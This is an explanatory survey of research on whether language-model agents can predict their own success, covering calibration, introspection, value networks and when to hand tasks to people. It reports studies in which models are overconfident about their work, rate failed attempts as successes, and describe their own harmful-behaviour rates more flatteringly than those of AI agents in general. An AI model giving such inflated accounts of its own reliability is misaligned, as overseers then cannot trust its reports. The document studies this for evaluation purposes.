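| 60% for five tasks (three succeed), 20% for the other five (one succeeds) | 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The calibration error is the average gap between forecast and success rate, taken over groups of tasks with similar forecasts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 or 0). A lower Brier score is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

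The first set of forecasts is calibrated but useless for choosing between tasks, and reinterpreting its numbers would not help. The second set is overconfident, with an average forecast 44 points above the success rate, but it separates successes from failures perfectly. Anyone with a record of past results could correct it by reading 90% as success and 80% as failure.

### Forecasts before, during and after a task

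In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its forecast. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake.

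Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better, while the other two model families showed no such trend. The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so the Claude trend is a good reason to repeat the test on later models.

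In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 longer software tasks. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and had to give a new forecast after every call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned about the task.

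The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the ones they went on to solve. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they failed, and their discrimination ended up worse than at the start. (An auto-suggestive delusion could have this effect, but the experiment didn't test for one.) Most of the OpenAI models discriminated better as they went along. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

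Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one copy of a model do the work and another forecast whether it would succeed. They tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. Before the work began, the forecaster could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change and judged whether it was correct, either directly or after looking for bugs.

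| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence in an ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC in an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
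| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In its ordinary reviews, Gemini gave its changes an average 77% chance of success, but only 22% worked. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easier and harder tasks.

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the reviewer's confidence. But with 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Claude's 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 in the review.

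The study also collected forecasts partway through the tasks. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its true success rate. It fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded. The Sonnet models' forecasts in the earlier study rose instead, but the prompt there requested only a probability, while this one included an instruction to look for signs of confusion. Whether forecasts rise or fall may therefore depend as much on the prompt's wording as on how the task is going.

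In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), three models forecast their own success on command-line terminal tasks from the task descriptions alone. The study used up to 32 attempts per task to measure each model's chance of success, which is much more precise than using one.

| Model | Success rate, TBLite | Overconfidence, TBLite | Success rate, TB2.1 | Overconfidence, TB2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
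| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 is by far the largest of the three models and had the best Brier score on TBLite (0.21, against 0.30 and 0.40). But it succeeded on 73% of the tasks, so it could overestimate its success rate by at most 27 points. GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B each overestimated by about half the maximum possible for that model, so part of GLM-5.2's advantage comes from succeeding more often.

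On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88% success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

Two models could agree on 88% because both judged the task rather than their own ability. To test for self-knowledge, researchers compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about that model. If the model predicts more accurately from the same evidence, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that the outsider lacks.

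In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of models on the same record of one model's behaviour, and asked them questions such as what the second letter of that model's answer to a new prompt would be. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama only to about 35%.

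In a further test, training GPT-4o on another model's answers, without any questions about itself, changed its behaviour. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and reads off the second letter. That would explain why the method failed for long outputs, such as naming the main character of a story the model would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

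*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that models trained on different data differ in many ways, so one might predict another poorly even if neither can introspect. The study compared models' judgments about language with the probabilities they gave to sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models do predict themselves better because they share their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require any awareness of how they process information.

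*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed that a test of introspection can mislead. In an earlier experiment, Llama models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict such labels equally well from the input alone. When they removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

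They also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, since a model could predict its answer by silently producing it. But that method would be adequate for forecasting.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer in a similar case, with and without the explanation. On balance, the explanations removed 11–37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations by outside models that had given the same answer. But 5–15% of the models' own explanations misled all five predictors about the model's answer.

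By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how their own and each other's answers would change, and found no sign of privileged access. The other model predicted the changes in a model's answers as well as that model did.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared several ways of predicting models' general tendencies, such as how often each model would give in to pushback or misuse tools in different situations. They measured 12 models and variants on nine evaluations.

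| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast for itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its forecast for itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for "capable AI agents in general", from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts for themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

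A model's answers about itself were no more informative than its answers about AI agents in general. They were also more flattering. When the question came with only a description, the model predicted a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for itself than for AI agents in general. Larger models weren't detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. Training a model on its own record helped in narrow cases, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the training. A target network has a similar fault, since its values describe an earlier policy.

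The positive results mostly concern single, short answers, which a model can work out while reading the question. Success on a long task depends on many later choices, so predicting it is probably closer to what Blandfort and Pawar tested. An evaluator can check for self-knowledge by having another model forecast the agent's success from the same task descriptions and the agent's past results. If the other model's forecasts have an equally high AUROC, there is no evidence that the agent's forecasts use information only the agent has.

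### What a spoken forecast shares with a Q-value

Language models and value-based agents both tend to overestimate how well they will do, but not necessarily for the same reason. Q-learning can overestimate because its training target takes a maximum over estimated values. A language model produces a forecast the same way it produces any other text, and it may have learned to sound confident from its training documents or from people who preferred confident answers.

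Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini review each other's work, with 25 changes in each comparison, and both were still overconfident. A wrong belief about one's own policy can't fully explain overconfidence about another model's work. However, the forecasts seem to guide decisions, so they count as beliefs in the sense used for the cliff-walking agent.

The value networks that some developers use to train language models provide a more direct link. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, a value network reads a partial answer and estimates the chance that the model will finish it correctly. PPO then reinforces choices that lead to better results than the network estimated.

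In the version that *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies, every position in an answer has the same training target, the final reward of 1 or 0. The target uses no maximum or bootstrapping, so maximization bias and the deadly triad can't cause the network's errors. But the network has to learn which steps were good from the final result alone.

Wang and colleagues measured these errors while an 8-billion-parameter model learned mathematics. They stopped each answer at nine points and had the model finish it 128 times from each point to find its real chance of success. The value network correctly predicted whether this chance would rise or fall by the next point 50.3% of the time early in training, and only 45.9% by the end. In one answer, a false claim about an equation cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the network's estimate rose by 4. Even a perfect network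 would score below 100% on this test, because small changes are hard to measure with 128 completions.

An ordinary value network estimates the value at each position separately. Wang and colleagues had theirs estimate how each token (a word or part of a word) changes the odds of success, and then add up the changes. The idea comes from Bayes' rule:

log-odds after the token = log-odds before + log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

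If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as likely in answers that end up correct as in those that end up wrong, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a 75% chance. With a fixed language model, the new network got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard network trained with the same loss. PPO uses the difference between the final result and the estimate. The sign of that difference was correct 15 to 20 percentage points more often at later checkpoints, and the trained model's average maths score was 8.4 points higher than with ordinary PPO.

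A bigger value network may not predict success more accurately. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained standard value networks with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. The average error was about the same at every size and varied sharply between random seeds.

The proposed alternative is a language model that reasons in writing about a partial answer and then scores it from 0 to 10. When trained on real outcomes, larger versions were more accurate. As with the bus engine, the value of a partial answer depends on the agent that will finish it. Even GPT-5 judged poorly when it had too little information about the model it was judging, so the prompt gives that model's size and recent success rate.

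Shan and colleagues trained their judge to give a forecast in words that also works as a value estimate. An ordinary value network produces a separate output, which the language model doesn't use when someone asks about its chances of success. Many developers also train without a value network and instead compare several answers to the same question. Errors in value networks therefore don't explain the overconfidence in the forecasting studies.

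### Picking the plan with the highest score

Maximization bias can affect a language-model agent directly if it drafts several plans, scores them and carries out the one with the highest score. Suppose there are ten equally good plans, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chance that all ten errors are below xσ is Φ(x)¹⁰, which reaches one half at x = 1.50. The winner's error is therefore above 1.5σ half the time. Its average, in units of σ, is slightly higher:

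∫ x × 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

If every plan has a 50% chance of success and σ is 10 points, the agent expects its chosen plan to succeed about 65% of the time. With 32 plans, the average error for the chosen plan rises to 2.07σ.

Scores from one model are likely to share some of their errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average excess is 1.54σ√(1 − ρ), or 0.77σ when ρ is 0.75.

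Choosing the plan with the highest score is still worthwhile when some plans are better than others. Suppose the plans' true chances of success also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent then expects its chosen plan to beat the average plan by about 22 points, but the real gain is about 11.

Suvarna and colleagues had three models score 32 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and pick the best. On TBLite, a random pick passed 42% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B's own pick 54% and GLM-5.2's pick 65%. A perfect judge would have reached 85%. But on one task from a harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, and its pick had a 3% chance of passing.

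When an agent chooses the plan with the highest score, scoring that plan a second time can correct its forecast, as in double Q-learning, if the errors in the two scores are independent. They may not be independent if the same model gives both scores.

### When to attempt, decline or hand over a task

If success earns g and failure costs l, an agent that wants the highest average profit should attempt a task when its chance of success is above

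l / (g + l)

Barkan and colleagues tested how models decide which tasks to accept by offering them nine Python tasks in a row. A model earned $1 if it solved a task it had accepted and lost $1 if it failed, so accepting was worthwhile only when its chance of success was above 50%. The model could solve half the tasks. It would earn nothing on average by accepting every task, and an average of 50 cents per offer if it predicted its success perfectly.

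The models could see their earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon cut its acceptances to about half the offers and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, even though it couldn't do half the tasks. The profits came mainly from accepting fewer tasks, since the models got only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Most of the models were given tasks that all of them had solved or all had failed, so they could have predicted their own success by judging how hard each task was in general.

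Given their forecasts, the agents made close to rational decisions, though they were somewhat risk-averse. But an agent that decides rationally can still lose money if its forecast is wrong. Suppose success earns a dollar and failure loses one. An agent that gives itself a 60% chance of success expects to make 20 cents on average, but if its real chance is 30%, it loses 40 cents on average.

Being able to hand a task to a person raises the chance of success an agent needs before it should attempt the task itself. Suppose success is worth $10, failure costs $20, and a person who always succeeds charges $4. Handing over earns $6, so the agent should attempt the task only if 10p − 20(1 − p) is more than 6, where p is its chance of success. That requires p to be above 87%. If the only alternative were to decline the task, p would need to be above 67%.

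Before comparing forecasts with these thresholds, an evaluator should convert each one to the success rate of past tasks with similar forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, Kaddour and colleagues found that fitting a curve to the results cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction doesn't change how the forecasts rank the tasks, though, and their AUROC of 0.58 is little better than guessing. Most corrected forecasts would be close to the overall success rate of 35%, so an agent with a threshold of 87% would hand over almost every task.

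Asking the models to look for bugs before giving a forecast also reduced overconfidence in all three, but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, which a simple correction could also have achieved. Claude's fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, which suggests that it found real faults, but this difference could be due to chance.

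Taking the lower of two forecasts, one made before the work and one after, also reduced calibration error, but it did not improve AUROC for GPT or Claude. Kaddour and colleagues suggest using forecasts from before the work to decide which tasks to attempt, and bug-finding reviews to decide which results to accept. For questions about harmful behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general.

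Training on real outcomes can improve discrimination as well. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state at every step its chance of eventually succeeding. If c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main reward for the forecast is

1 − (c − Y)²

The agent gets the highest average reward by reporting its real chance of success. When that chance is 30%, saying 30% earns an average reward of 0.79, while saying 80% earns 0.54. Training on recorded attempts raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three text-based environments. Part of this gain came from knowing how far an attempt had gone, since a predictor that used only the step number and output length did better than the trained agent in two of the environments. With the influence of step number and output length removed,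 the agent's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81. When the agent trained on its own new attempts in one environment, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it solved as many tasks as before.

Early warnings may be harder to get on longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three families of uncertainty measures on agents doing long research tasks and concluded that early uncertainty doesn't predict failure. Even Hathidara's trained agent mainly learned to recognize tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its forecast can therefore help decide whether to hand over a task at the start, but is less useful for deciding whether to abandon and restart an attempt already under way.
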